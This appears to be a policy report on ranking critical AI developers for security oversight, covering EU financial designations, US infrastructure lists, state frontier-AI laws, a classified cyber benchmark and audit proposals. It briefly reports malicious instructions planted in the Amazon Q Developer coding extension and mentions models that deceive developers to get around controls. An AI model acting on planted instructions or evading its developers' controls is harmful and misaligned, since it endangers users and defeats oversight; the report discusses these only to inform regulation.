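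British officials could act sooner than their EU counterparts. Cedar failed the EU's first step because only 7.5% of banks would struggle to leave it, but the Treasury could still designate it if those banks handled most of the country's payments. But Cedar could not predict the Treasury's decision from its own figures, and outsiders could not check whether the Treasury had treated Cedar and its rivals alike.

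### The companies' response

The designated companies made few complaints in public. Google Cloud and the London Stock Exchange Group welcomed their EU designations, and Amazon Web Services said it had been preparing, according to National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector*. Companies have good reason not to criticize a new supervisor publicly, and they could object in confidential replies before the decision. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) says the authorities carefully reviewed all the relevant information, but not how many providers objected or whether any objection changed the authorities' minds.

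The concerns raised were mostly about duplication and scope. Wraight reported that Bloomberg, now on both lists, called for "a coherent global approach". EU and British supervisors had already agreed in January 2026 to share incident reports and risk analyses and to coordinate on-site inspections, according to Mondaq's *EU–UK Financial Regulators Collaborate On Oversight Of Critical ICT Third-Party Providers*. This should spare companies from answering the same questions twice in Europe, but the agreement doesn't cover rules elsewhere.

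The Treasury stressed that it would designate few companies and oversee only their systemic services. EU supervisors must let a provider explain how a recommendation would affect its customers outside finance. This safeguard is reasonable because a cloud provider may use the same software for a bank and a hospital, and a change made for one could disrupt the other.

### A register of who relies on which model

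In a July 31, 2026 statement, European supervisors set out how financial firms should manage the risks from frontier AI models, according to Mondaq's *Frontier AI And DORA*. The statement puts no new legal duties on AI developers, though their customers may demand more from them in contracts.

Ranking developers would require more detail than a list of contracts provides. A useful register entry might record that a bank screens payments for fraud with a particular version of Cedar's model, which it gets through a software company and which runs on Elm's cloud. The entry would also give the bank's fallback and when the bank last tested it. The purpose matters because a bank may use the same model to summarise meetings and to block suspicious payments, and it could manage for weeks without the summaries.

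The register should replace "highly difficult to move" with a test. The bank could run a week of past payments through a rival's model and record how many decisions changed and how long the switch took. Form3 already does something comparable with cloud computing. According to The Paypers' *HM Treasury names five new UK CTPs*, it runs its payment service on several clouds at once so that payments continue if one fails. A bank that kept a second model ready would depend less on either developer, unless both models ran on the same cloud.

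With these data, supervisors could rank developers by the harm their customers would suffer, instead of only sorting them into critical and not critical. As with Alder and Birch, they could multiply the harm per day by the number of days needed to recover. Suppose 500 banks would each lose 1 unit a day without Cedar but could switch in a day, for a total loss of 500 units. Ten payment companies that would each lose 5 units a day and need 30 days to switch would lose 1,500. Counting customers would give the banks 50 times as much weight as the payment companies, even though the payment companies would suffer three times the harm.

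Entries would also have to be recent. The first EU designation round ran from April to November 2025, and the European Commission lets supervisors use data from the end of the previous year. A bank could change models twice in that time. Annual reports may be enough for cloud contracts, but firms should probably report whenever they start or stop using an AI model for a critical function.

Even a perfect register would miss most of the harm from theft, since the victims might be people the thief attacked with the help of Cedar's model rather than Cedar's customers. A developer with no financial customers could have the most dangerous weights. The method works better for tampering, because supervisors could use a register to see which banks to warn if they found a backdoor in a particular version. A spy could also use it to work out which developer to attack in order to reach a particular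 bank, so supervisors would have to guard it closely.

A register limited to finance would also misrepresent which developers matter most. A developer with few bank customers might still be essential to hospitals, power companies or the government. Financial supervisors cannot require hospitals to report which models they use, so another regulator would have to collect that information.

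## National infrastructure lists and the proposal to add AI

Europe's supervisors list suppliers to the financial sector, while the US government has been trying since 2006 to list what matters most across the whole economy. It recognises 16 critical infrastructure sectors, such as energy, financial services and information technology, each with a lead agency. Officials first listed physical assets, then functions the country can't do without, then companies. AI has no sector of its own, and in 2026 two Washington groups proposed creating one.

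### Assets, functions and companies

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) maintains the asset and function lists and also ran the chemical programme. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2022) examined both lists.

| | Asset list | National critical functions | Systemically important entities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started | 2006 | 2019 | 2024, with a forerunner in 2013 |
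| Unit | A site, or linked sites that one event could disrupt | A service, such as supplying water | A company or other organisation |
| Criteria | Deaths, economic loss, length of mass evacuation, harm to national security | Failure or corruption would be debilitating for security, the economy, or public health or safety | Disruption could cause nationally significant harm that spreads |
| Result | Two levels, with 1,404 entries in May 2021 | 55 functions, unranked | A list of organisations |
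| Use | Grants to states, hurricane response | Studying how failures spread | Deciding who gets government help and attention first |

The asset list ranks sites by criticality alone. A site reaches Level 1, the top grade, if losing it would pass minimum thresholds on at least two of the four measures. That means harm on the scale of Hurricane Katrina or the September 11 attacks. Only 88 of the 1,404 entries were at Level 1. The government does not publish the thresholds or the names.

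A frontier developer would have trouble qualifying for Level 1. An outage would probably not kill many people quickly or force a city to evacuate, so the developer would have to meet both of the remaining thresholds, for economic loss and national security. Theft of its model weights might do great harm to national security, but under the law behind the list, assets are assessed by the harm that their destruction or disruption would cause.

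When CISA uses the functions, it starts with a service and works down to the subfunctions, systems and assets that support it. It used this approach to study the pandemic and the 2021 cyber attack on the Colonial Pipeline. For the pipeline, analysts traced how refineries on the Gulf Coast would slow down once they had nowhere to store fuel, and how demand for fuel trucks would exceed supply.

This framework would suit AI better than a list of sites. An analyst could start with the function "provide medical care" and work down to the reading of scans, then to the software a hospital uses, the developer whose model is inside it and the cloud that runs the model. The definition also covers corruption of a function, so it includes tampering. But the framework does not rank the functions. Two regional officials told GAO that with 55 functions and no priorities among them, everything was equally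 critical.

The third list is made up of companies rather than sites. National Security Memorandum 22, which President Biden signed in April 2024, called for this list of systemically important entities. A 2013 executive order had already required officials to identify entities where a cyber incident could have catastrophic regional or national effects. Listing companies works better than listing sites for a developer that can run its models in many data centres, but it is crude for Google, because one entry would cover its models, chips and cloud. The government does not appear to have published the names, so outsiders can't tell whether any AI developer is on the list.

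### What went wrong with the asset list

The asset list relies on state officials to nominate sites, but few do. Of 56 states and territories, 10 sent nominations or updates in fiscal year 2017, 6 in 2018, 11 in 2019, 1 in 2020 (when DHS didn't ask for updates) and 14 in 2021, according to GAO. Thirty-one sent nothing in the whole period. Virginia, which has one of the world's largest clusters of data centres, took part from 2017 to 2019 but not in 2021.

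States told GAO in 2013 that nominations took a huge number of hours, and some lacked the expertise to model what would happen if a complex system failed. They also had little to gain. The federal emergency agency, FEMA, counts a state's listed assets when it divides up security grants, but the count made up only about 10% of the formula, and legal minimums fixed much of the money. Even so, the incentive led some states to nominate borderline sites. States nominated 421 assets from fiscal year 2018 to May 2021, while the list grew by 38. CISA rejected most nominations, often because a state hadn't documented the economic loss or shown that deaths would be "prompt".

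Hardly anyone used the result. Three of the 12 regional CISA advisers whom GAO interviewed consulted the list to a limited degree when planning visits, and one of six states used it regularly. None of the officials responsible for the four sectors GAO studied, including information technology, did so. They gave several reasons:

- The thresholds did not reflect cyber attacks or extreme weather, which officials considered the most common threats.
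- The list ignored dependence between sites. It could include a major hospital and leave out the water system without which the hospital would have to evacuate.
- It judged most sites one at a time, as the grid's thresholds do, and so missed the risk of an attack on many transformers with the same flaw.
- The estimates of harm were unreliable. One adviser, who had two weeks to check dozens of entries, called them "a total guess".

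GAO chose its interviewees from six of CISA's ten regions and four of the 16 sectors, and warns that their views may not be typical. But people inside CISA largely agreed with the interviewees. A senior official said the programme was no longer finding important infrastructure that the agency didn't already know about. Officials did think the programme had been useful in its early years, and they still searched the list for vulnerable sites when a hurricane approached.

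The complaint about transformers is the most serious for AI, because thousands of organisations may rely on one model. If each loses only a little, no single customer's site will reach a national threshold.

### The lists and CISA in late 2026

GAO has closed five of its six recommendations as implemented. CISA's guidance for fiscal year 2025 lets states nominate assets using cyber attack scenarios, and the agency has promised to review the thresholds regularly. In March 2024, CISA decided that the thresholds were appropriate, two years after its senior officials had called them out of date. GAO closed the recommendation on state participation because CISA had contacted the states and changed its procedures, but GAO does not say how many states now reply.

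The recommendation still open at GAO's last update was to write down goals for the functions framework. CISA had said it would do this alongside a national risk plan due in April 2025. The White House has since begun work on a National Risk Register, and CISA's new strategy includes analysing infrastructure data to support it, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Issues 2030 Strategy to Bolster National Cyber Defense*.

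CISA has far fewer people to do this work than it had two years ago. At a Senate hearing on November 19, 2026, its workforce was put at nearly 1,000 below its January 2025 level, a loss of about a third, according to MeriTalk's *Trump’s CISA Nominee Faces Senate Scrutiny Over Budget Cuts, AI Threats*. MeriTalk's *White House Details Cyber Policy Reorganization, CISA Hiring Push* reports that six days later the White House announced that CISA had added more than 200 people in essential roles and expected to hire more than 400 others in the coming months. Even if CISA makes all those hires and nobody else leaves, its workforce will still be hundreds below the January 2025 level.

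The administration's 2027 budget proposal goes in the opposite direction by cutting CISA's funding and staff. Reports differ on the size of the cut. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) puts it at up to $707 million and 766 jobs, while MeriTalk puts it at $385 million and about 867 jobs. Some of the cuts would affect the analysts a ranking depends on. A centre that models how failures spread between sectors would lose $18.5 million, most of its budget, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The proposal would also cut about 60% of CISA's penetration tests, or 240 tests, in which staff try to break into a company's systems with its permission. That implies CISA runs about 400 tests now and would run about 160 after the cut, across all 16 sectors.

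### The proposal to make AI a sector

In August 2026 a nonprofit group proposed that the president designate AI as a critical infrastructure sector. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Invisible Backbone* defines the sector as the organisations, facilities, technologies and industries whose primary purpose is to develop, train, deploy and run AI systems. It has four components:

- Model development and software, including training, model weights and safety evaluation.
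- Computing infrastructure, meaning the data centres and hardware that run AI.
- Hardware design and manufacturing, from chip design to fabrication and its supply chain.
- Operational and delivery systems, the platforms through which customers use the models.

The sector includes outside infrastructure built specifically for AI, such as the fibre that links AI data centres or a power plant on the site of one. People will argue over the phrase "primary purpose", because TSMC makes chips for phones as well as for AI, and Amazon's cloud also hosts ordinary websites. The definition covers facilities as well as organisations, so officials could include one of Amazon's AI data centres and leave out the rest of the company, but they would have to decide building by building.

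CISA has four tests for a new critical infrastructure sector: the sector's members must provide common functions, disrupting them must be debilitating, existing rules must fail to manage the risk, and the sector must benefit from coordination. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that AI passes all four.

The evidence is thinnest on the second test. Much of it measures how widely people use AI, such as a 2024 survey in which 64% of federal employees said they used AI applications at least several times a week. That doesn't show what would fail if the applications stopped working. A July 2025 attack on Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant, is better evidence. The attacker slipped malicious instructions into the official version of an extension with 964,000 installations, and only a syntax error kept them from running. The incident shows how far tampering at one supplier could reach,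 but not how much damage it would have done.

### What designation would trigger

The president could designate AI as a critical infrastructure sector in a new memorandum, without waiting for Congress. Under the proposal, the sector would get a lead agency, a place in the national risk plan that officials send the president every two years, and intelligence estimates that agencies could share with companies where the law allows. The lead agency would work with industry on security standards. It could also coordinate financing, faster permits and use of the Defense Production Act to protect essential supplies. Members of a designated sector can get federal services, often free, such as help responding to an attack, according to CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*.

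Designation would also bring AI companies under an incident-reporting law. CISA's draft rule gives covered companies 72 hours to report a serious cyber incident and 24 hours to report a ransom payment (Mondaq, *Scope Issues For Cos. To Consider Ahead Of Cyber Rules*). CISA was still finalising the rule in September 2026 (Geller, 2026, *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*). These mandatory reports could improve a ranking by showing which providers attackers reach, but they would miss any theft that a company hadn't noticed.

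Designation would not require security audits. Americans for Responsible Innovation separately recommends that Congress direct CISA to set up a task force to audit the physical, cyber and personnel security of AI data centres. The task force would then help develop enforceable standards for the whole supply chain. The proposal does not mention audits of developers' offices or chip factories.

The proposal would set priorities within the sector in two ways. Officials would name the systemically important AI companies, and government resources, security standards and risk-reduction efforts would go to them first. CISA and NIST, the federal standards institute, would also classify AI systems by how advanced they are, their intended use, the sector that uses them and their possible effect on health, safety and security.

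These questions are sensible for a model but work badly for other providers, because a chip has no intended use beyond computing and a data centre may run hundreds of models. The proposal also has no thresholds, weights or rule for turning a classification of systems into a ranking of companies. Suppose one developer has the most capable model and sells it mainly for writing advertisements, while another has an older model that hospitals use to read scans. An auditor worried about theft should visit the first developer, but one worried about a stoppage should visit the second. The classification collects the right facts about both developers but does not determine which one to audit.

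### A narrower sector for data centres

The American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) proposes designating only AI data centres, with CISA as the lead agency. To keep the sector small, it would include only data centres that need more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI, a threshold taken from a 2025 executive order on faster permits. CISA and NIST would write minimum cyber security standards that vary with the sensitivity of a site's work, its size and how critical its shared power and water systems are.

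Officials set the 100-megawatt threshold to decide whose construction permits to speed up. Under it, the sector would include a 120-megawatt site used only for experiments but not a 60-megawatt site that runs models for hundreds of hospitals, however sensitive its work. The plan aims mainly to keep computing available, so it offers less protection against theft, although it notes that federal law requires no background checks for people with access to commercial AI data centres.

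The proposal's best idea is to make agencies map what data centres depend on. The water, energy and communications agencies would have to trace these links and run exercises together, which would deal with the problem of the hospital and its water supply. Utilities are worth including because attackers target them. Volt Typhoon, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government, spent ten months inside the network of the electricity and water department in Littleton, a small town in Massachusetts.

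On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones hit three Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. This is the plan's most striking example of an attack, but an American infrastructure sector might not cover it. American Security Project itself notes that no legal framework defines what obligations the US government has to privately owned AI sites abroad.

### The case against a new sector

Many AI companies arguably belong to a sector already. CISA leads the information technology sector, and Americans for Responsible Innovation wants it to lead the AI sector too, so if AI became its own sector, a large cloud provider could have the same lead agency and much the same duties as before. Matt Hayden, a former DHS official, told CyberScoop that ANCHOR-CI, a scheme DHS introduced in July 2026, lets CISA's director add individual companies to existing sectors. There are so few frontier developers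 that the director could add them quickly. A new sector would need agreement across the government on who leads it, and Hayden expects a turf war, since the Commerce and Treasury departments already have large roles in AI policy.

In 2024 the White House declined to make space systems a sector because, officials said, space was already part of so many sectors that a separate one made no sense. They also rejected the bioeconomy, which covers industries based on biology, because its risks weren't distinctive enough. Americans for Responsible Innovation replies that AI differs because, unlike space, it has no regulators for its main functions, and because the theft of model weights, distillation and the poisoning of training data have no parallel elsewhere. This reply works well against the comparison with the bioeconomy but less well against the one with space, because the group's own evidence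 that AI runs through government, finance, energy and software resembles the argument officials made against a space sector.

Supporters have a stronger point about responsibility. According to the news site ClearanceJobs, Representative Andy Ogles told a House hearing that current rules do not make clear which agency should understand the risk to data centres or lead the response to an attack. Someone does need to take on those duties, but the government could assign them to a team within the information technology sector, so the gap alone doesn't justify a new sector.

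Critics also doubt that a label would protect anyone while CISA is so short of staff. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told ClearanceJobs that Washington tends to call things critical without creating the means to protect them. Bob Kolasky, who used to run CISA's risk centre, told CyberScoop that the 16 existing sectors vary widely in how they function. A new sector could even do harm by adding to the demand for CISA's limited services. If CISA had only 160 penetration tests a year to offer, each one it gave to an AI company worth hundreds of billions of dollars would leave one fewer for a town's water utility, which can't afford to buy its own.

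Both groups accept that CISA needs more capacity. American Security Project asks for more money and staff, and Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to fund security research and a stronger federal role. Americans for Responsible Innovation also argues that companies can guard their own systems but can't coordinate a defence across sectors against a foreign state. That is a good reason to share intelligence that AI companies can't buy, but a weaker reason to give them free security tests, since those are available commercially.

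Some critics also worry that information sharing could be used to monitor dissenters. Boguslaw (2026), in *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters*, reports that industry groups want AI companies and federal law enforcement to exchange more information on US citizens, and links this to the campaign for a designation. Companies do face violence, such as the attacks on data centres' power equipment with homemade explosives that American Security Project describes. A police warning about a bomb is plainly justified, but the same channel could carry reports on people who only campaign against a data centre. Neither proposal has a rule to prevent this, apart from the condition that sharing be lawful.

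The biggest problem for auditors is that a sector can be enormous. CISA expects its reporting rule to cover more than 300,000 organisations in the existing 16 sectors, and belonging to a sector doesn't determine which of them should be audited first. A list of systemically important companies might settle the order, but Americans for Responsible Innovation has so far proposed only that officials make one. The asset list went mostly unused even though it had secret thresholds, a legal mandate and grant money. The proposal also doesn't require hospitals or utilities to record which models they use, as the EU requires banks to do. Without those records, officials would have to guess at much of the harm that losing a developer would cause.

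## The legal thresholds that single out AI developers

The groups that want an AI infrastructure sector leave officials to decide later which companies matter most. Lawmakers in the European Union and three US states have already singled out some developers by how much computation goes into their models, and the states also use revenue. The federal government has its own secret test, based on how well a model can hack.

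| Rule | Test | Starts | Published framework | Independent audit | Incident reports | Theft of model weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ training operations | August 2025 | No | No | Yes | General duty of cyber security |
| California, SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations; extra duties above $500 million in revenue | January 2026 | Yes | No | Within 15 days | Framework must describe protection |
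| New York, RAISE Act | As in California | January 2027 | Yes | No | Within 72 hours | As in California |
| Illinois, SB 315 | As in California | January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 | Yes | Yes, every year | Within 72 hours | As in California, with an audit |
| US executive order | Classified test of hacking ability | June 2026 | No | No | No | Covers only the government's access |

A framework here is a developer's written account of how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. The state laws define a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

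### Training computation

The number of arithmetic operations used to train a model is a rough guide to how capable it will be. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The three states set the threshold ten times higher, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026).

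A common way to estimate training compute is to multiply the number of weights by the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data, and then by six. A model with 1 trillion weights and 10 trillion tokens of training data would need about 6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the EU threshold and below the American ones. With 20 trillion tokens the total would be 1.2 × 10²⁶, and the state laws would apply too. California and Illinois also count later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer can't avoid the threshold by splitting its training into stages.

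The total leaves out the computation a model uses when it answers questions, so a model that reasons for longer can solve harder problems without any change in its training figure. Distillation weakens the measure further, because it can give a smaller model much of a larger one's ability with little computation. In the law's opening findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), California's legislators accept that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

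The EU's threshold creates only a presumption. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the developer of a model above the threshold can argue that the model poses no systemic risk, and the European Commission can designate a model below it as posing systemic risk. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria the Commission considers, including test results and the model's reach. A model is presumed to have a high impact if its developer makes it available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

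That threshold is the closest any of these rules comes to measuring dependence, but it is crude. A model that ten thousand shops use to write product descriptions would meet it, while a model used only by a single payment network would not, even if the network could not run without the model.

### Revenue

The three states place most of their duties on a "large frontier developer", which has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. A smaller frontier developer must report serious incidents and publish basic facts about each new model, such as its intended uses, but does not have to publish a framework.

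New York adopted this definition by amending its RAISE Act. The act originally covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million of computing to train, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026). The governor signed it on December 19, 2025, and signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendments introduced California's revenue test and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, the new maximum is 0.005% of that revenue.

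Revenue shows whether a company can afford to comply, and California's law describes its target as "well-resourced" developers. It is fair to spare a start-up some paperwork, but its model weights are as useful to a thief as those of an equally capable model from a large company, and it probably has fewer people guarding them.

The test also takes effect with a delay. Suppose a start-up trains a leading model in early 2028 and its revenue passes $500 million that autumn. It becomes a large developer on January 1, 2029, and Illinois's audit requirement applies to it 90 days later, on April 1. By then the model is more than a year old, and the company may have replaced it. The test counts affiliates' revenue too, so a small laboratory that belongs to a large retailer counts as large from the start.

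### What the state laws require

California's law took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). A large developer must publish a framework, follow it and review it at least once a year. The framework must describe how the company protects unreleased model weights from unauthorised transfer or modification by insiders or outsiders. The law sets no minimum standard for that protection, so a company could describe modest precautions and still comply.

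In California and Illinois, unauthorised access to a model's weights is a reportable "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model and used it without killing or injuring anyone, the developer would have no duty under that rule to tell either state. By contrast, developers must report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if this happens outside a test and materially raises the risk of a catastrophe, even if nobody is hurt. A ranking of developers by how often their models are stolen would therefore miss most thefts if it relied on these reports.

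Illinois is the only one of the three states to require independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). New York's legislators dropped an audit requirement from their bill, MultiState reports. The text of the Illinois law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, sets out how the audits will work from January 1, 2028:

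- The developer hires an outside auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result.
- The auditor can see all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents. The developer may insist that the auditor read them on site and may restrict note-taking.
- The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any material deviations and assesses the company's internal controls.
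- Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy.

Illinois requires every large developer to be audited every year, so it doesn't need to rank them. The weakness is that the auditor checks each company against its own framework. If a framework promises that two people must approve any access to model weights, and the auditor finds engineers who can get in alone, the report would record a violation. Without that promise, the same access wouldn't break the law, though a careful auditor might still mention it when assessing internal controls.

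California has since tried to increase the supply of auditors. According to CIO Dive, Governor Newsom signed two laws in autumn 2026, one under which independent organisations can assess AI models and another that creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence. The assessment scheme is voluntary, according to Senator McNerney's office, so a developer with poor security can decline to take part.

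### The classified test of hacking ability

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. The order, published as the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up a process with these steps:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA develop a classified benchmark of models' advanced cyber capabilities, with a threshold.
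2. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer that chooses to take part gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government together choose which trusted partners get the model early, with the aim of strengthening critical infrastructure.

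The order rules out any mandatory licence or approval for new models. Latham & Watkins point out that the 30-day period comes before the release to trusted partners, so the government would see a model earlier than under a review tied to public release.

Testing a model directly avoids the main fault of counting operations, because a test can include a small, efficient model and exclude a large, less capable one. But the benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so it would miss a model that was poor at hacking but excellent at helping to design a pathogen. A developer also can't be sure of the result until the model exists, but it needs to protect the weights as soon as training starts to produce something valuable.

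The order does little to ensure that protection. Its cybersecurity and insider-risk requirements apply to the access a developer gives the government. They don't require the developer to secure its own copy, and the order doesn't provide for audits to check whether it has.

Importance to users becomes relevant only at the end of the process. The order directs CISA to help operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. If these operators come to rely on those models, the designated models will eventually be important to users, partly because they were designated.

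### What has been put in place since June

The White House said it had finished the framework by the August 1 deadline, but would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). Officials had discussed the framework with OpenAI and Anthropic, and sources told Politico that the vetting would cover only American developers' top products (Semafor, *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*). The framework was still unpublished on September 10 (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

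A coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups wants the government to publish its AI review framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials largely left open-source developers out of the framework's preview. A company that has seen the rules can prepare for them, while a smaller rival has to ask the government whether they apply. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts this secrecy with the EU's public criteria.

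De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts the case for reviewing powerful models before release but argues that the threshold should be public. American export controls have long worked this way. The government publishes the encryption key length or processor performance that triggers a rule but keeps its assessment methods classified. Semafor's columnist thinks the secrecy matters less, because the science of testing is too young for officials to have much to hide, and early private access to new models could help the government with attack and defence.

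De Mooy has the better argument, since a company can learn whether a rule applies without seeing the test questions. But the comparison with encryption slightly overstates the similarity, because engineers agree on how to measure key length, whereas a score for hacking ability depends on which tasks the testers choose and how long they let the model try. De Mooy also suggests a public screen based on computation or capability. A computation screen would be easier to apply, but it would bring back the faults of counting operations.

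Officials also acted informally while they were writing the framework. De Mooy describes a two-week restricted release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and an export-control order that shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days.

On September 29 the president and six companies signed a voluntary one-page accord on AI safety, described in Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Each company promised internal controls on its models, a team to make sure the controls work, an independent external auditor and a board committee to oversee them. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic as the companies that attended a follow-up meeting. They agreed to hire an auditor by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027.

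If they keep to those dates, they will have auditors a year before Illinois requires them. The controls Crowell & Moring describe mostly concern what models do, such as hacking or gaining unauthorized access to systems. An auditor could confirm that a company monitors its models well without checking who could copy their weights. Nvidia is an odd fit for the same reason, since it mainly supplies chips and its customers would learn little about those chips from an audit of its models.

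The accord has no threshold, because companies join by signing, but Congress could add one. Crowell & Moring write that the FRONTIER Act, a bill then before Congress, includes independent third-party evaluation along with many of the accord's other ideas.

### RAND's three regimes

In their RAND comparison of older security regimes, Mitch and colleagues also design three regimes for AI developers. All three deal with security directly, and they select companies in different ways.

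| | SAFE-AI | SecureAI | FASSO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | A regulator in the Commerce Department, under a new law | The federal programme that approves cloud services | An industry consortium |
| Who is covered | Developers of general-purpose models | Developers whose models federal agencies use | Developers that join |
| How it assigns tiers | By training computation | By the sensitivity of the data and the harm from a compromise | No tiers |
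| Who audits | Government staff | An accredited assessor that the developer chooses | A third-party auditor |
| Strongest penalty | Fines and a halt to training or release | Loss of authorisation | Loss of certification and public disclosure |

SAFE-AI sorts developers into three tiers, using thresholds that Mitch and colleagues offer only as an illustration. Tier 1 would cover developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, who would have to defend against state hackers, undergo regular audits and let government teams try to break in. Tier 2, from 10²³ to 10²⁶, would have basic security rules and yearly audits. Developers below 10²³ would register their models and certify themselves. The regulator would visit companies with repeated incidents more often.

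Developers would report how much computing they used for training, and their reports could contain errors, as some chemical plants' reports did. But they would also have to name the source of that computing, so the regulator could check the totals against the cloud provider's records.

SAFE-AI handles theft better than the state laws do because it would require developers to report stolen data or unauthorised access within 72 hours, whether or not anyone was hurt. It also has no revenue exemption, although Mitch and colleagues suggest capping total fines at a share of revenue, such as 2%. A critical violation could cost $10 million initially and $5 million more for each day it continued, but under a 2% cap the regulator could fine a start-up with $90 million in revenue no more than $1.8 million, even if its model was among the most capable in the world.

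SecureAI comes closest to ranking developers by the mission their models serve. A developer whose model helps an agency with personnel files would need the lowest level of authorisation. If intelligence analysts used the same model on top-secret material, the developer would need the highest level, equivalent to the strictest of RAND's five security levels. An authorisation might last two years, with a new assessment after any major update to the model.

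This approach rates only the harm from tampering with or compromising a model, so a developer's level would not rise even if an agency could not work for a day without its model. It also leaves out everyone outside the federal government, and a developer that found the rules too demanding could avoid them by no longer selling to agencies.

FASSO would audit every member against the same standards and publish the results in a registry. Mitch and colleagues expect weak standards, because a consortium that demanded too much would lose members. But they see an advantage in letting engineers who know the systems choose the most cost-effective measures. The White House accord resembles this design. Its signatories plan to meet regularly to set standards, which Crowell & Moring thinks may raise antitrust concerns.

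Mitch and colleagues argue that the choice of regime depends on how much harm the theft of a model could do. If it could cause a catastrophe, they think the case for SAFE-AI is strong despite its cost to industry, but if the danger is milder, they favour the voluntary schemes. They also describe a fourth option with no formal regime, in which the government shares intelligence and offers developers penetration tests and staff vetting.

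### The proposal for frontier AI auditing

Brundage and colleagues propose a market of private auditors, both commercial and non-profit. Their audits would cover much more than security:

- deliberate misuse of a model, for example in a cyber attack
- unintended behaviour, such as errors that harm users
- information security, including theft of models and user data
- wider social effects, such as addiction to AI

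For each kind of risk, an auditor would check the company's claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and the industry's best practice. The comparison with best practice would catch a company that never promised to restrict access to its weights. Because the audits are so broad, a company could pass most of one while its weights remained poorly protected. It is also hard to find an auditor with expertise in four subjects, and Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors with different skills work together.

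They define a frontier system as one whose performance is no more than a year behind the best. This threshold moves with the field, so it doesn't go out of date as a fixed number of computing operations does. However, somebody has to judge which models are a year behind, and a developer that stopped improving its models could drop out of scope even if hospitals still used its old one.

Brundage and colleagues recommend the lowest of their four levels of audit assurance as a baseline for all frontier AI, and the second level as a near-term goal for the companies closest to the state of the art. At the second level, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on what the company tells them and look at risks across the whole company. The proposal ranks developers by capability and does not address how much others depend on them, although it also calls for strong audit requirements when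 governments buy AI for health or defence.

The plan for return visits would give auditors a more useful schedule than an annual rule. Auditors would review slow-changing matters such as governance at intervals, return after a major release or a serious incident, and use automated monitoring for anything that changes daily. Each finding would state its assumptions and lapse when they no longer held. For example, if a developer moved its weights to a new data centre, the finding about who could access them would lapse.

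To keep auditors honest, Brundage and colleagues want waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, rules against developers shopping for a lenient auditor, and a body that can withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Some of the paper's authors work for organisations that evaluate, certify or insure AI, so they could gain from a larger market for audits. But this conflict of interest doesn't explain the proposals that would make auditors' work harder.

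### Thresholds and what users depend on

The next table applies these tests to three invented developers, all of which operate in the EU and the three states. Maple is a very large company. Rowan is a start-up with a powerful model that only hobbyists use. Hazel sells a modest general-purpose model that 300 hospitals use to decide which patients to treat first.

| | Maple | Rowan | Hazel |
|---|---|---|---|
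| Training operations | 5 × 10²⁶ | 2 × 10²⁶ | 4 × 10²⁴ |
| Revenue last year | $20 billion | $90 million | $60 million |
| Hacking ability | High | High | Low |
| State laws | Framework, incident reports and, in Illinois, audits | Basic facts about models and incident reports | Nothing |
| EU AI Act | Systemic risk presumed | Systemic risk presumed | Documentation and copyright duties; systemic risk only if the Commission designates the model |
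| Executive order | Probably covered | Probably covered | Not covered |
| SAFE-AI | Tier 1 | Tier 1 | Tier 2 |
| SecureAI | Depends on federal use | Outside | Outside, unless a federal agency uses it |

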